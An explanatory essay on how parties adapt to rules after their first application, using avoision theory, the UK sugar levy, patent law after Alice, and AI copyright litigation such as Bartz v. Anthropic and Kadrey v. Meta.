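# How people and companies adapt to AI rules after the rules are first applied

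## Rules, first applications and the ways people respond

Rules about artificial intelligence include statutes, guidance from regulators, court interpretations of older law such as copyright, and policies that AI companies publish to bind themselves. At first, the people affected have only the text to go on. Eventually a judge, an official or a company has to decide a real case under that text in public, and this decision is the rule's *first application*. Anyone with something at stake then has a reason to reconsider what they do and what they claim. An *adaptation* is a change in conduct or claims that follows from how someone applied a rule, or from how people expect someone to apply it.

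People and companies can adapt to a rule in ways that serve its purpose or defeat it, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which has happened. Recorded violations may fall because people behave better or because they have found a gap in the rule.

### From text to first application

Courts work out part of a rule while applying it. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter started from the assumption that judges fill gaps, combine doctrines and apply old rules to new situations, and that the result in one case then affects a whole class of later ones.

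The American company Aereo shows how much the text of a law can leave open. US copyright law gives owners the exclusive right to perform their works publicly. Aereo let each customer tune an individual antenna and stream nearly live television over the internet, so that each stream formally went to only one customer. On June 25, 2014, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this was a public performance. Rosenfeld, Koonce and Feder (2014) reported the ruling in *The Big Picture* the same day.

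Aereo lost, mainly because the majority believed that Congress had intended, decades earlier, to bring retransmissions of television under copyright. This narrow reason gave other companies a rough idea of which services the law covered. A rival television service had cause to worry, while a cloud storage company, which also sends people copies of works on request, could take some comfort from the Court's care to limit its decision. A first application can also show companies what breaking a rule costs, but they often learn this late, because a ruling on liability can leave damages to a later stage or to a settlement.

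Some rules leave people much less to find out when they are first applied. The United Kingdom's levy on soft drinks, announced in March 2016 and in force from April 2018, charges producers and importers 18 pence per litre for drinks with 5 to 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 24 pence per litre for drinks with more. The sugar thresholds and the rates were both public two years before anyone had to pay.

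### Five responses

Suppose a town limits parking on its main street to two hours so that more shoppers can find a space. Leaving in time is *fitting the rule*. Moving the car one bay along every two hours, and so taking up a space all day, is *avoision*, which obeys the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose. Rubbing the warden's chalk mark off the tyre is *evasion*, which breaks the rule and hides the breach. Switching to shops in another town is *withdrawal* from the rule's reach. Lobbying the council for a four-hour limit, or for a more generous reading of "parking", is an attempt at *rule revision*.

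The borders are less clear in practice. The Tax Policy Center's *Tax Cheats, Dodgers, Avoiders, And Evaders* defines evasion as the intentional violation of a known legal duty. Avoision falls in what it describes as a big grey area, where advisers rely on novel interpretations that might or might not survive a challenge.

The law professor Leo Katz made the word "avoision" known in his 1996 book *Ill-Gotten Gains*, although a British think tank, the Institute of Economic Affairs, had used it in the title of a 1979 volume, *Tax avoision*. Katz applies it to acts "hovering in the limbo between legitimate avoidance and illegitimate evasion" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1996). In one of his stories, two actresses, Mildred and Abigail, compete for the same part, and Mildred knows that Abigail has been unfaithful to her husband. Threatening to expose Abigail unless she skips the audition would be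 blackmail, so Mildred instead posts a letter to the husband, timed to arrive during the audition, and tells Abigail that it is on its way. Abigail stays at home to intercept it, and Mildred gets the part.

Most lawyers would say that such gaps exist because drafters cannot make words match purposes exactly. Katz thinks this is wrong, or at least incomplete, because people look for loopholes even where no drafter is involved. In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, Katz admits to feeling better about misleading someone than about lying outright, even when neither carries legal liability. On Katz's account, form matters in morality itself, and Mildred has done nothing immoral. Larry Alexander, in a review of *Ill-Gotten Gains*, calls the position deeply counterintuitive and rejects it. The dispute matters to the study of AI rules only because it bears on whether better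 drafting could end avoision.

A later result suggests that it could not. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, treat a legal system as a function that picks out the legal options from those available to a person. For example, someone under deadly attack might be able to kill the attacker, be killed or escape. Killing is illegal if escape is possible but lawful self-defence if it is not, so a person who wants to kill can gain by closing off the exit first. Katz and Sandroni prove that a legal system is immune to people adding or removing options in this way only if it ranks all conceivable options on one list and always requires the highest one available.

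Ordinary law does not rank acts and harms on a single list. The defence of duress permits a person to help in a robbery to escape severe pain. The person is also free to choose between severe pain and the loss of a treasured manuscript, but the law does not excuse helping in a robbery to save the manuscript. A single list would have to place the robbery level with the pain, and the pain level with the lost manuscript, but the robbery below the lost manuscript, which is impossible. Rules against circumvention run into the same difficulty and have only limited success. The theorem establishes that openings exist, but empirical evidence is needed to find out how many people will use them, and at what cost.

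For sorting real conduct, the criteria in Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), *Red Teaming AI Policy*, are more practical. Avoision must comply with the letter of the law, run contrary to its intent and bring some economic benefit compared with compliance. One of their precedents is Japanese whaling, which used an exemption for scientific research to kill about 330 whales a year. (They also sort possible avoision of the EU's AI Act by the part of the Act that it targets.)

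A company that works close to the limit of a rule risks a court later deciding that it crossed that limit. Giblin and Ginsburg (2015), in *We (Still) Need to Talk About Aereo*, treat Aereo as the archetype of a business that designed its technology around earlier court rulings to stay outside the copyright owner's rights. This looked like avoision until June 2014, when the Supreme Court held that the design infringed those rights, which meant it did not meet the first of the three criteria.

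### When adapting pays

Behind all five responses lies a simple calculation, of a kind that Nussim (2019), in the *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics*, traces to the economics of crime in the 1970s. A party adapts when the cost of changing is less than the expected loss that the change avoids:

*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

Here *C* is the cost of the change, *p*₀ the chance of a penalty if nothing changes, *p*₁ the chance after the change, and *L* the size of the penalty.

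In an invented example, a company faces a possible £10 million penalty, which its lawyers think is 10% likely. A redesign would cost £2 million and lower the chance to 5%. That would reduce the expected penalty by only £0.5 million, so the company does nothing. Then a regulator penalises a competitor for the same design, and the lawyers raise their estimate to 30%. Lowering the chance to 5% would now reduce the expected penalty by £2.5 million, so the redesign is worth doing, even though the text of the rule and the size of the penalty haven't changed.

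The company has other choices, however. With the chance at 30%, the expected loss from doing nothing is £3 million, and the options might compare as follows (invented figures, in £ million):

| Response | Cost | Chance of penalty afterwards | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the rule | 2.0 | 5% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Avoision | 0.5 | 15% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Evasion (penalty doubles if caught) | 0.2 | 20% | −1.0 | −1.2 |
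| Withdrawal | 4.0 | 0% | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Rule revision | 0.3 | 24% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Avoision is the best option here because it is cheap, even though it leaves three times as much risk as an honest redesign. If the regulator announced that the workaround did not count, the chance of a penalty would return to 30% and fitting the rule would become the best option. The best response therefore depends heavily on what officials do after the first application.

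Real estimates are rougher. Yew and colleagues cite a cost of up to €400,000 to bring some AI systems into line with the AI Act, and maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A company that expected a €35 million fine would spend €400,000 to lower its chance of being fined by just over one percentage point. If it expected a tenth of that fine, it would need a drop of more than eleven points. The fine people expect therefore matters more than the statutory maximum, and before the rules are first applied, that expectation is mostly guesswork.

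The formula also treats an organisation as a single decision-maker. Galanter reports a finding that insurance companies take some large claims to court even when settling would be better for the company, because the employee who settled would put their career at risk.

### Telling adaptation from coincidence

People change their conduct all the time, so some changes will follow a ruling by chance. To judge whether a ruling caused a change, researchers can use the timing, counts from before and after, the parties' own statements, and a comparison with parties the rule did not affect.

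The UK soft drinks levy is a good practice case because the data are unusually complete. In *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) used 209,637 observations of drinks on supermarket websites. Before the announcement, 51.7% of drinks in the affected categories exceeded the 5-gram sugar threshold. Fifty days after the announcement, that share had barely changed. Fifty days before the levy took effect, it was 19.5 percentage points below the earlier trend, and by February 2019 it was 33.8 points below.

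Fruit juices and milk-based drinks, which were exempt, serve as the comparison. The share of them above the threshold also fell below its trend, by 7.9 points. Subtracting this from the drop for levied drinks leaves about 26 points, a more cautious estimate of the levy's effect, though it could be too low if the levy also led producers to change exempt drinks. The most telling detail is that after the levy began, Scarborough and colleagues found a peak in the number of drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams of sugar. This is *bunching*, the clustering of regulated parties just on the lighter side of a legal line, and a general shift in taste would be unlikely to produce it. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, a follow-up at one supermarket, found that the share of drinks below the threshold kept rising slowly until March 2020. The government wanted less sugar in drinks, and the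 range on sale did contain less, though the 2020 study counts products and not sales.

Statements by the parties can show motives that counts don't. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, also decided in June 2014, the Supreme Court changed the law on which inventions are eligible for a patent. Within 18 months, initial rejections on eligibility grounds in the affected technologies rose by 31%, according to Van Pelt's *U.S. Patent Office Report Shows Improving Post-Alice Patent Examination Outcomes*. Patent lawyers openly discussed how to avoid such rejections. INNOVATE Magazine, from the American Intellectual Property Law Association, advised readers to "Avoid Group 3600", a set of examiners with high rejection rates. IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* (2017) described putting words such as "Artificial Intelligence" in a title or abstract to steer an application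 towards friendlier examiners, and noted a drop in filings classed as business methods. Such advice is strong evidence of intent, but weaker evidence that applicants followed it or that it worked.

The same episode shows why a comparison group is needed. After the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) gave its examiners new guidance in 2018, their decisions in the affected technologies became more uniform. USPTO's *Adjusting to Alice* (2020) found a similar change in technologies that *Alice* had not affected, and so no distinct effect from the guidance. Without that comparison, the guidance would have seemed to be the cause. Guidance from January 2019 did have a distinct effect. In it, officials revised the rule by adopting a new reading, which did much to reverse the effects of *Alice* on examination without a change to the statute.

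Toole and Pairolero (2020) explain in their methods supplement that they left out applications filed after each event because applicants might have redrafted them in response. That would have distorted the results, since the study was meant to measure how examiners behaved.

A change in behavior that comes soon after a rule is first applied can still have another cause. A lawsuit may reveal new facts in documents that would have prompted further claims whatever the judge decided. New technology can also cause the change, which is a constant worry in AI, where a company may drop a design simply because a newer model has made it obsolete.

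### Which disputes reach a court

The other rival explanation is selection. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In their model, summarised by Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, each dispute sits on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Both sides estimate its position with some error, and they go to trial when

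*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *P*ₚ and *P*_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, *C* is the combined cost of a trial, *S* the combined cost of settling, and *J* the damages.

When a case is close to the standard, a small disagreement about the facts produces a big disagreement about the plaintiff's chance of winning. If the plaintiff places the case exactly at the standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, they estimate that chance at 50% and 16%. If both place the case two standard deviations lower than that, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%. The parties barely disagree about clear cases like this and settle them, so the cases that go to trial are the close ones.

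Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of all trials. Klerman and Lee report that this prediction has held up poorly, but that the basic point about selection has held up in most studies. In one sample of medical malpractice claims, 10% of claims involving a real error went to trial, compared with 23% of claims without one.

It is risky to infer trends from court records because of selection, meaning that a new rule can change which cases reach a judge. After the Supreme Court's *Twombly* and *Iqbal* decisions required more detail in complaints, researchers compared how often judges dismissed cases before and after. Gelbach (2012), in *Locking the Doors to Discovery?*, objected that the parties had changed their behaviour too, so the two sets of cases were no longer alike. Hubbard (2011), in *The Problem of Measuring Legal Change*, makes the same objection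 about filing and settlement. Klerman and Lee hold that careful inferences are still possible, which seems right, but a raw win rate is not enough to support them.

Some parties choose which cases to fight. Galanter distinguishes "one-shotters", such as a person injured in a car accident, from "repeat players", such as the insurance company on the other side. The injured person wants the money, while the insurer expects hundreds of similar claims and can afford to give up money in one case to get a better rule for the rest. It settles cases that threaten to produce a bad precedent, fights the promising ones and lobbies over the text of the rules. Galanter therefore expected precedents to favour repeat players. The essay is openly speculative, and Galanter concedes that only a small fraction of litigation concerns what the rule should be. But a large body of later research supports its claim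 about the success of repeat players, according to *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"*. AI companies and large publishers are repeat players in this sense, and most individual authors are not. The first application of a rule may therefore result from one party's strategic choice to let that case, and not another, reach a decision.

People and companies can adapt before any case is decided. More than half of the eventual shift in soft drinks came before the levy took effect. Several AI rules are at a comparable stage, with public text and dated duties but no decided cases. Changing conduct at this stage is *anticipation*. The evidence for it is thinner because there is no ruling to date it from, and parties are responding to guesses about where the line falls and what the penalty for crossing it will be. In 2025 Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act,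 so they had to argue largely from precedents in other fields.

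## Piracy claims by authors after Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for copying their books without permission. The case led to an early ruling on whether US copyright law lets a company train a generative model on books, and then to the largest copyright settlement in US history. Since then, many copyright owners suing AI companies have added a claim about how those companies got their copies, separate from any claim about training.

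### Alsup's ruling

In early 2021 Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company then took at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. All three are *shadow libraries*, online collections of works that people copy and share without permission. In 2024 Anthropic switched to print books, buying millions of them, many second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic put the pirated and scanned files in a central library that it planned to keep "forever", and its engineers selected books from it for training.

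Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* on June 23, 2025. Anthropic's defence was *fair use*, which allows some copying without permission and depends on four factors, including harm to the market for the work. Alsup assessed separately whether fair use covered the training, the scanning and the pirated library.

Alsup held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave users a copy of their books, and he compared training to a person reading widely and then writing something new. He held that scanning was fair use on the narrower ground that each digital file replaced a paper copy Anthropic had bought, and no file left the company. He held that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never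 to train on them, so training could not justify having them.

The central question was whether downloading a book and training on it are one use or two. Anthropic argued that it had copied the books only to train models, so the same justification covered every step. Alsup responded by citing a 1992 case about the oil company Texaco, in which the court had looked separately at articles in a central library, in employees' desk collections and in the laboratory. He also doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the copy at once and then deleted it. But he did not base his decision on that point, so he left open whether a company could lawfully do this.

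The ruling was also provisional, because Alsup had only refused to decide the library issue in Anthropic's favour before trial. He later explained that the company could argue fair use again to the jury, according to *List of Cases in which Authors adopt the Shadow Library Strategy* (2025) on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, runs the website, which tracks AI copyright suits.

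### The settlement and the damages arithmetic

The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025, before a jury heard the case. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed works. By April 2026, copyright owners had claimed 91.3% of the works and validly opted out for only 1,802. The authors and publishers give up claims about past copying and training but keep any claims about what Claude produces and Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed against the settlement.

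The size of the sum comes from *statutory damages*, which a copyright owner can claim without proving any loss. The court picks an amount for each work, from $200 to $150,000, with $750 as the ordinary minimum. The number of copies makes no difference. Anthropic admitted that it had copied each training book so often that even an estimate would be impractical, but a thousand copies of one novel still count as one infringed work. For the listed works, the totals are:

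| Basis | Per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, before fees and costs | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic had feared having to pay far more. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Settlement Unlikely to Spur Wave of AI Copyright Deals* (2025) reported that the class Alsup certified covered millions of books and could have exposed the company to as much as $1 trillion. Maximum damages on seven million works would come to $1.05 trillion. The final list of works is much shorter, partly because it leaves out duplicates and books whose owners had not registered them with the US Copyright Office in time.

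Courts award statutory damages per work, so authors who win on piracy gain no further statutory damages by also winning on training. For the same reason, Alsup's finding that training was fair use did not reduce what Anthropic might owe for the same books. Edward Lee makes both points on ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

Authors who claim piracy as well as training are more likely to recover damages, but the most they can recover stays the same. Suppose 1,000 books are at stake at $750 each, and the authors have a 20% chance of winning on training and a 60% chance on piracy. If the two chances are independent, the authors have a 68% chance of winning at least one claim (1 − 0.8 × 0.4). Their expected recovery is $150,000 with the training claim alone, $450,000 with the piracy claim alone and $510,000 with both. In practice the chances are linked, because a judge who sees downloading as part of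 training can reject both claims for the same reason.

### How the claims spread

Edward Lee uses the term "Shadow Library Strategy" for suing over the first download from a shadow library as an infringement in itself, apart from any training. His graphic *Shadow Library Strategy*, published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World on November 7, 2025, shows such claims against nine companies, namely Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA, Databricks, Apple, Salesforce, OpenAI, Microsoft and Bloomberg. It omits Google, probably because Google has its own database of scanned books, and Elon Musk's xAI, which no one had yet sued.

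In December 2025 a group of writers including John Carreyrou, who had opted out of the Anthropic settlement, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others. The writers alleged that the companies infringed first by downloading their books and again by making more copies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*. Two months later Lee listed a suit against Adobe and called this strategy "ever-popular", as quoted in Criminal Law Library Blog's *U.S. Map of Copyright Suits v AI Companies* (2026). On March 17, 2026, the publisher of Chicken Soup for the Soul sued eight companies at once, including Google. Its lawyers traced the whole practice of downloading pirated books to an OpenAI employee's download from LibGen in 2018, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Lawsuit Links AI Copyright Infringement to a Single Act*.

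Large publishers followed in May 2026, when Elsevier and others sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the publishers built the case around two issues that had decided the earlier rulings for AI developers, one of which was whether the company had obtained its copies lawfully.

Lee also counts all US copyright suits against AI companies, including those unrelated to piracy. His site listed 65 suits in December 2025, 80 in *Updated U.S. Map of Copyright Suits v. AI Companies* (2026), 97 in *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) and 128 in *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026). The May figure appears in beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (2026).

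| Date | Suits | New suits per week since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2025 | 65 | – |
| February 7, 2026 | 80 | 1.6 |
| March 27, 2026 | 97 | 2.5 |
| May 5, 2026 | 105 | 1.4 |
| July 19, 2026 | 128 | 2.1 |

The total nearly doubled in seven and a half months, but this is weak evidence of Bartz's effect. The pace varies without a clear trend, and the series starts only after the settlement. The maps also include some unusual cases, such as suits against a shadow library and one that Google filed against another company. Individual cases are more useful because their dates and documents show what the lawyers knew and when.

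The clearest example is the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic. Concord, Universal and others were already suing the company over song lyrics when Alsup ruled in Bartz. Seven weeks later, on August 11, 2025, they asked to add a piracy claim, saying they had only recently discovered that the pirated books contained lyrics. Anthropic called this a "bait and switch". Bloomberg Law reported that Anthropic had earlier tried to link the publishers' case to the authors' case, and that the publishers had successfully resisted by pointing out that the authors' case was about piracy and theirs was not.

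If Anthropic's account is right, the publishers knew of the piracy allegations well before they tried to use them. That would make Alsup's ruling a more likely trigger than the discovery of new facts, though the publishers may not have known that the files contained lyrics. They failed to get the claim into the first suit, which delayed them by less than six months. On January 28, 2026, they filed a second suit that included the claim and also named Mann and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as defendants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026).

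Strike 3 Holdings, which owns adult films, began looking into Meta in January 2025, when it learned that Meta had admitted, in a separate suit by authors, to obtaining pirated books through BitTorrent. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system in which users download pieces of a file from one another and upload pieces at the same time. Strike 3 already kept an archive of internet addresses that had shared its films, so it searched the archive for Meta's addresses. It says that it found 47 of the company's corporate addresses, and then others that behaved in similar ways. It alleges that these addresses torrented at least 2,396 films between 2018 and 2025. At $750 to $150,000 per film, damages would total between $1.8 million and $359 million.

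Strike 3's investigation began with Meta's admission. The company sued on July 23, 2025, a month after Alsup's ruling, so anyone who looked only at the filing date would probably mistake the ruling for the cause.

Strike 3's case against Meta also shows a practical advantage of suing over the download. Meta argued that Strike 3 had to allege that its films had trained particular models, and cited suits against Google and Databricks in which judges had required this of authors. Judge Eumi Lee disagreed in her June 11 *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026). She wrote that the authors in those suits had complained about copying during training, while Strike 3 complained about the torrenting. A copyright owner with a piracy claim can therefore survive a motion to dismiss without knowing what is in a company's training data, which companies rarely disclose.

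### The Kadrey order of March 2026

The authors' suit that Strike 3 had noticed was *Kadrey v. Meta*, a proposed class action filed in July 2023 over the training of Meta's Llama models. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the named authors' training claim because their lawyers had offered no meaningful evidence of harm to the market for their books. The authors still had a *distribution claim*. They alleged that Meta had directly infringed copyright by uploading books to other BitTorrent users while downloading them.

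They then asked to file a fifth version of their complaint, adding a claim for *contributory infringement*, which makes one party liable for helping another to infringe. The facts were the same, but they now argued that Meta's uploads had helped strangers on the network make illegal copies. Chhabria allowed the filing on March 25, 2026, in *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026), but explained at length why the authors' lawyers did not deserve permission.

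The lawyers could have added the contributory claim in November 2024, when they added the distribution claim. They told Judge Chhabria that they had lacked the evidence until only weeks earlier, when Meta produced documents that made its conduct clear. Chhabria called this "a bunch of doubletalk". If the contributory claim had required those documents, so would the distribution claim, which the lawyers had pleaded without them. In his view, the idea "apparently didn't dawn on them" until they saw that Entrepreneur Media, a business publisher, had included a contributory claim in its new suit against Meta. He would have preferred them to admit that they had missed an issue in a novel case.

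This is unusually direct evidence of imitation, because lawyers rarely explain where they got a claim, and here a judge who had overseen the case for years named the source. But Chhabria wrote "apparently" because he was inferring the source, and the lawyers did not concede it. He gave stronger reasons to reject their explanation than to accept his own, since they could have got the idea elsewhere. The timing does fit his inference, as Entrepreneur Media's suit was on Edward Lee's graphic by early November 2025, and Chhabria was handling both cases.

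The authors' lawyers had copied the contributory claim from Entrepreneur Media's complaint before Chhabria had decided whether that claim could go ahead. Chhabria suggested that they hurried because they had realised Meta might have a defence to the distribution claim, based on how torrenting works, that would not defeat a contributory claim.

Chhabria "reluctantly granted" the authors' request to add the contributory claim, mainly for the sake of other authors. If the case went ahead as a class action on distribution alone and Meta won, those other authors might lose the right to bring a contributory claim later, through no fault of their own. Adding the claim would also do Meta little harm, because Meta already had to defend against the same claim by Entrepreneur Media on the same timetable. So Entrepreneur Media's suit probably gave the authors' lawyers the idea for the claim, and it certainly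 helped them get permission to add it.

### Whether Bartz was the cause

The Kadrey authors pursued the piracy strategy before the Bartz authors did, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World has noted. On January 13, 2025, five months before Alsup's ruling in Bartz, Chhabria let them add torrenting claims and ordered Meta to give testimony about its uploading (PayAuthors, *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims*, 2026). The Kadrey authors were also the first plaintiffs to argue, in a motion for summary judgment, that taking books from shadow libraries was an infringement separate from training.

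Authors suing Meta also argued that downloading pirated books should be judged separately from training, but they lost that argument two days after Alsup accepted it in Bartz. Judge Chhabria found that all the downloads the authors had identified "had the ultimate purpose of LLM training", so the fair use defence covered them too. Edward Lee thinks the two rulings may be compatible because the evidence differed. Anthropic had built a permanent library for many purposes, while Meta had fallen behind its rivals and wanted the books specifically to train Llama. If he is right, a company's liability for the same download could depend on what it wrote about its plans in internal emails.

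By late 2025, one judge had accepted the separate piracy claim, another had rejected it, and no appeals court had ruled on either decision. The case in which the judge accepted the claim had settled for $1.5 billion. Lee gives that success as the simple reason for the strategy's popularity. The explanation is convincing, because a piracy claim costs little to add to a complaint and the settlement showed how much it could be worth.

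The Kadrey authors later made their case more like Bartz. They proposed a new class definition that required copyright registration, a central feature of the Bartz class, and began to stress Meta's "non-training uses" of books. Chhabria allowed the new definition in the same March 2026 order.

The settlement may also have prolonged the uncertainty. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, for permission to appeal the class certification, and the request was fully briefed when the parties agreed terms. The settlement ended the chance of that review. This fits Galanter's account of how repeat players avoid bad precedents, although a possible trillion-dollar bill was reason enough to settle. The Kadrey authors have since asked for permission to appeal their defeat on training, citing the divergent rulings as a reason, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order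 Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

### The defendants' response

Meta's lawyers reacted to a new precedent faster than any plaintiff had. Hours before Chhabria issued his March 25 order, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox Communications, an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026) reports that a jury had awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion against Cox. The justices ruled unanimously, according to Orrick's *Cox Communications Secures Historic Supreme Court Victory in Internet Copyright Case* (2026), an account by Cox's lawyers.

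Under the new standard, a company that provides a service is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A plaintiff can prove this by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. The decision made the Kadrey authors' new claim harder to prove on the same day that they won permission to add it. *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that Meta, in the Entrepreneur Media case, notified Chhabria of the decision that day.

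The Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox* has so far helped Meta less than it might have hoped. On March 30 Chhabria refused to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's claims. He reasoned that downloading through torrents required Meta to upload the works too, which enabled others to infringe, according to MLex's *Meta fails to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's US copyright claims* (2026). He did not mention *Cox*. In ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta's motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's contributory infringement claim* (2026), Edward Lee points out that much of the opinion concerned what Meta knew, although the Supreme Court had just made intent the test. This looks like a gap in the opinion that Meta can press later in the case.

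Judge Eumi Lee applied *Cox* in the Strike 3 case in June and still let the case continue. She wrote that giving employees access to servers and internet connections would not have been enough on its own. But Strike 3 had plausibly alleged that Meta set up an algorithm and a group of private servers for torrenting copyrighted works, which could count as encouragement. Her decision may not help the Kadrey authors much. Strike 3 alleges that Meta helped its own employees infringe, while the Kadrey authors allege that it helped strangers who happened to be on the same network. The decision also rests on allegations that Strike 3 still has to prove.

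NVIDIA tried a similar defence, comparing its software for building AI models to Cox's internet service. The judge let the contributory claim against it go ahead in limited form. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that the case depended on small scripts within the software that allegedly found and downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. Plaintiffs now have good reason to aim contributory claims at specific tools like these rather than at a company's general services.

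Meta also defends the uploading itself. It argues that any uploads were "part-and-parcel" of a fair use because BitTorrent was the more efficient way to obtain the datasets and, for the shadow library Anna's Archive, the only way to get them in bulk. This argument extends Chhabria's own reasoning about downloads. Rightsholders in three related cases wanted to rebut it with evidence of how OpenAI and Anthropic had torrented similar data. A magistrate judge refused their request, Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, and the defence itself remains undecided.

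There is much less evidence that AI companies have changed how they acquire data because of Alsup's ruling. The best-documented change came before it. Anthropic had become "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", and in February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, formerly of Google's book-scanning project, to find another source. This was six months before Bartz sued and sixteen months before Alsup ruled, so Anthropic was anticipating legal trouble, though it kept the pirated files. Meta was doing the opposite at the time. One employee torrented Anna's Archive from April to June 2024, according to testimony that Judge Eumi Lee quotes.

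Court cases are also poor evidence of more recent changes, because most concern copying done years earlier. The incentives to avoid piracy are clearer. A company that pirates books now risks statutory damages for each one, and the settlement doesn't protect Anthropic for anything it did after August 2025. Buying and scanning a print copy is much safer, since Alsup expressly approved it.

Alsup's ruling protects authors' right to be paid for a copy of a book, but not for training on it. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences in spring 2024, then let the conversations lapse and bought print books in bulk. Authors earn nothing from the sale when those books are second-hand. The piracy claim has brought authors about $3,000 per book for past downloads, before fees, but a company that buys used books to avoid a similar bill in future would be following Alsup's rule.

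Publishers have meanwhile sued a supplier of pirated books, the shadow library WeLib. A group of them filed the suit on June 16, 2026, and on November 9 a federal judge in Manhattan awarded them the maximum statutory damages, according to the Association of American Publishers' *Publishers Applaud Default Judgment Against WeLib Pirate Site* (2026). According to Law360's *Book Publishers Win $19.5M Default Judgment Against WeLib*, the total was $19.5 million for 13 publishers, which would cover 130 works at $150,000 each. The judge also ordered hosting companies and internet providers to disable the site's domains. That order may matter more than the damages, because the judgment was by default and the publishers had to sue the site's operators without knowing their names.

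## Evidence of market harm after Kadrey v. Meta

On June 25, 2025, Judge Chhabria rejected thirteen authors' claim over the training of Llama in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* He added that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, and that these authors had "made the wrong arguments". He then set out an argument that could win and the evidence it would need. Publishers Weekly headlined its report *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*.

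### Why the authors lost

Chhabria treated harm to the market for the copied work as the most important of the four fair use factors. He considered three ways training might cause such harm.

One argument was that a model might reproduce the books, so that people would read its output instead. This failed because neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. Another was that authors might lose the fees AI companies would otherwise pay for permission to train. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee. If that counted as harm, owners would win on the market-harm factor every time.

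The remaining possibility was *market dilution*, in which people use a model to flood the market with competing books, which need not copy any sentences from the originals. Chhabria thought this argument could win, but the authors had not mentioned it in their complaint or their own motion. One of their experts briefly discussed reports of AI-written books on Amazon. Meta's expert had found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books. Although Meta had the burden of proving fair use, the authors offered no data to rebut its evidence, so Chhabria decided the factor in Meta's favour.

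### How dilution is supposed to work

The argument is that people can write books quickly with a language model, then sell them or give them away. Some readers choose these books over books by human authors, or never find the human authors' books among so many others. Human authors then earn less and have less reason to write, which is the harm that copyright exists to prevent.

Plaintiffs also have to connect this harm to the copying. Chhabria reasoned that training a model on copyrighted books makes it better at writing competing ones. He therefore compared the present market with one in which companies train models only on other text, rather than one without language models. Suppose a gardening writer would sell 10,000 books a year if there were no language models, 8,500 if companies trained them only on books out of copyright, and 7,000 if they trained them on everything. The copying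 would then account for 1,500 of the 3,000 lost sales.

Chhabria expected the market harm to vary from work to work. To him, news articles and gardening guides seemed vulnerable, but Agatha Christie's novels did not. However, he thought a flood of AI-written books could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

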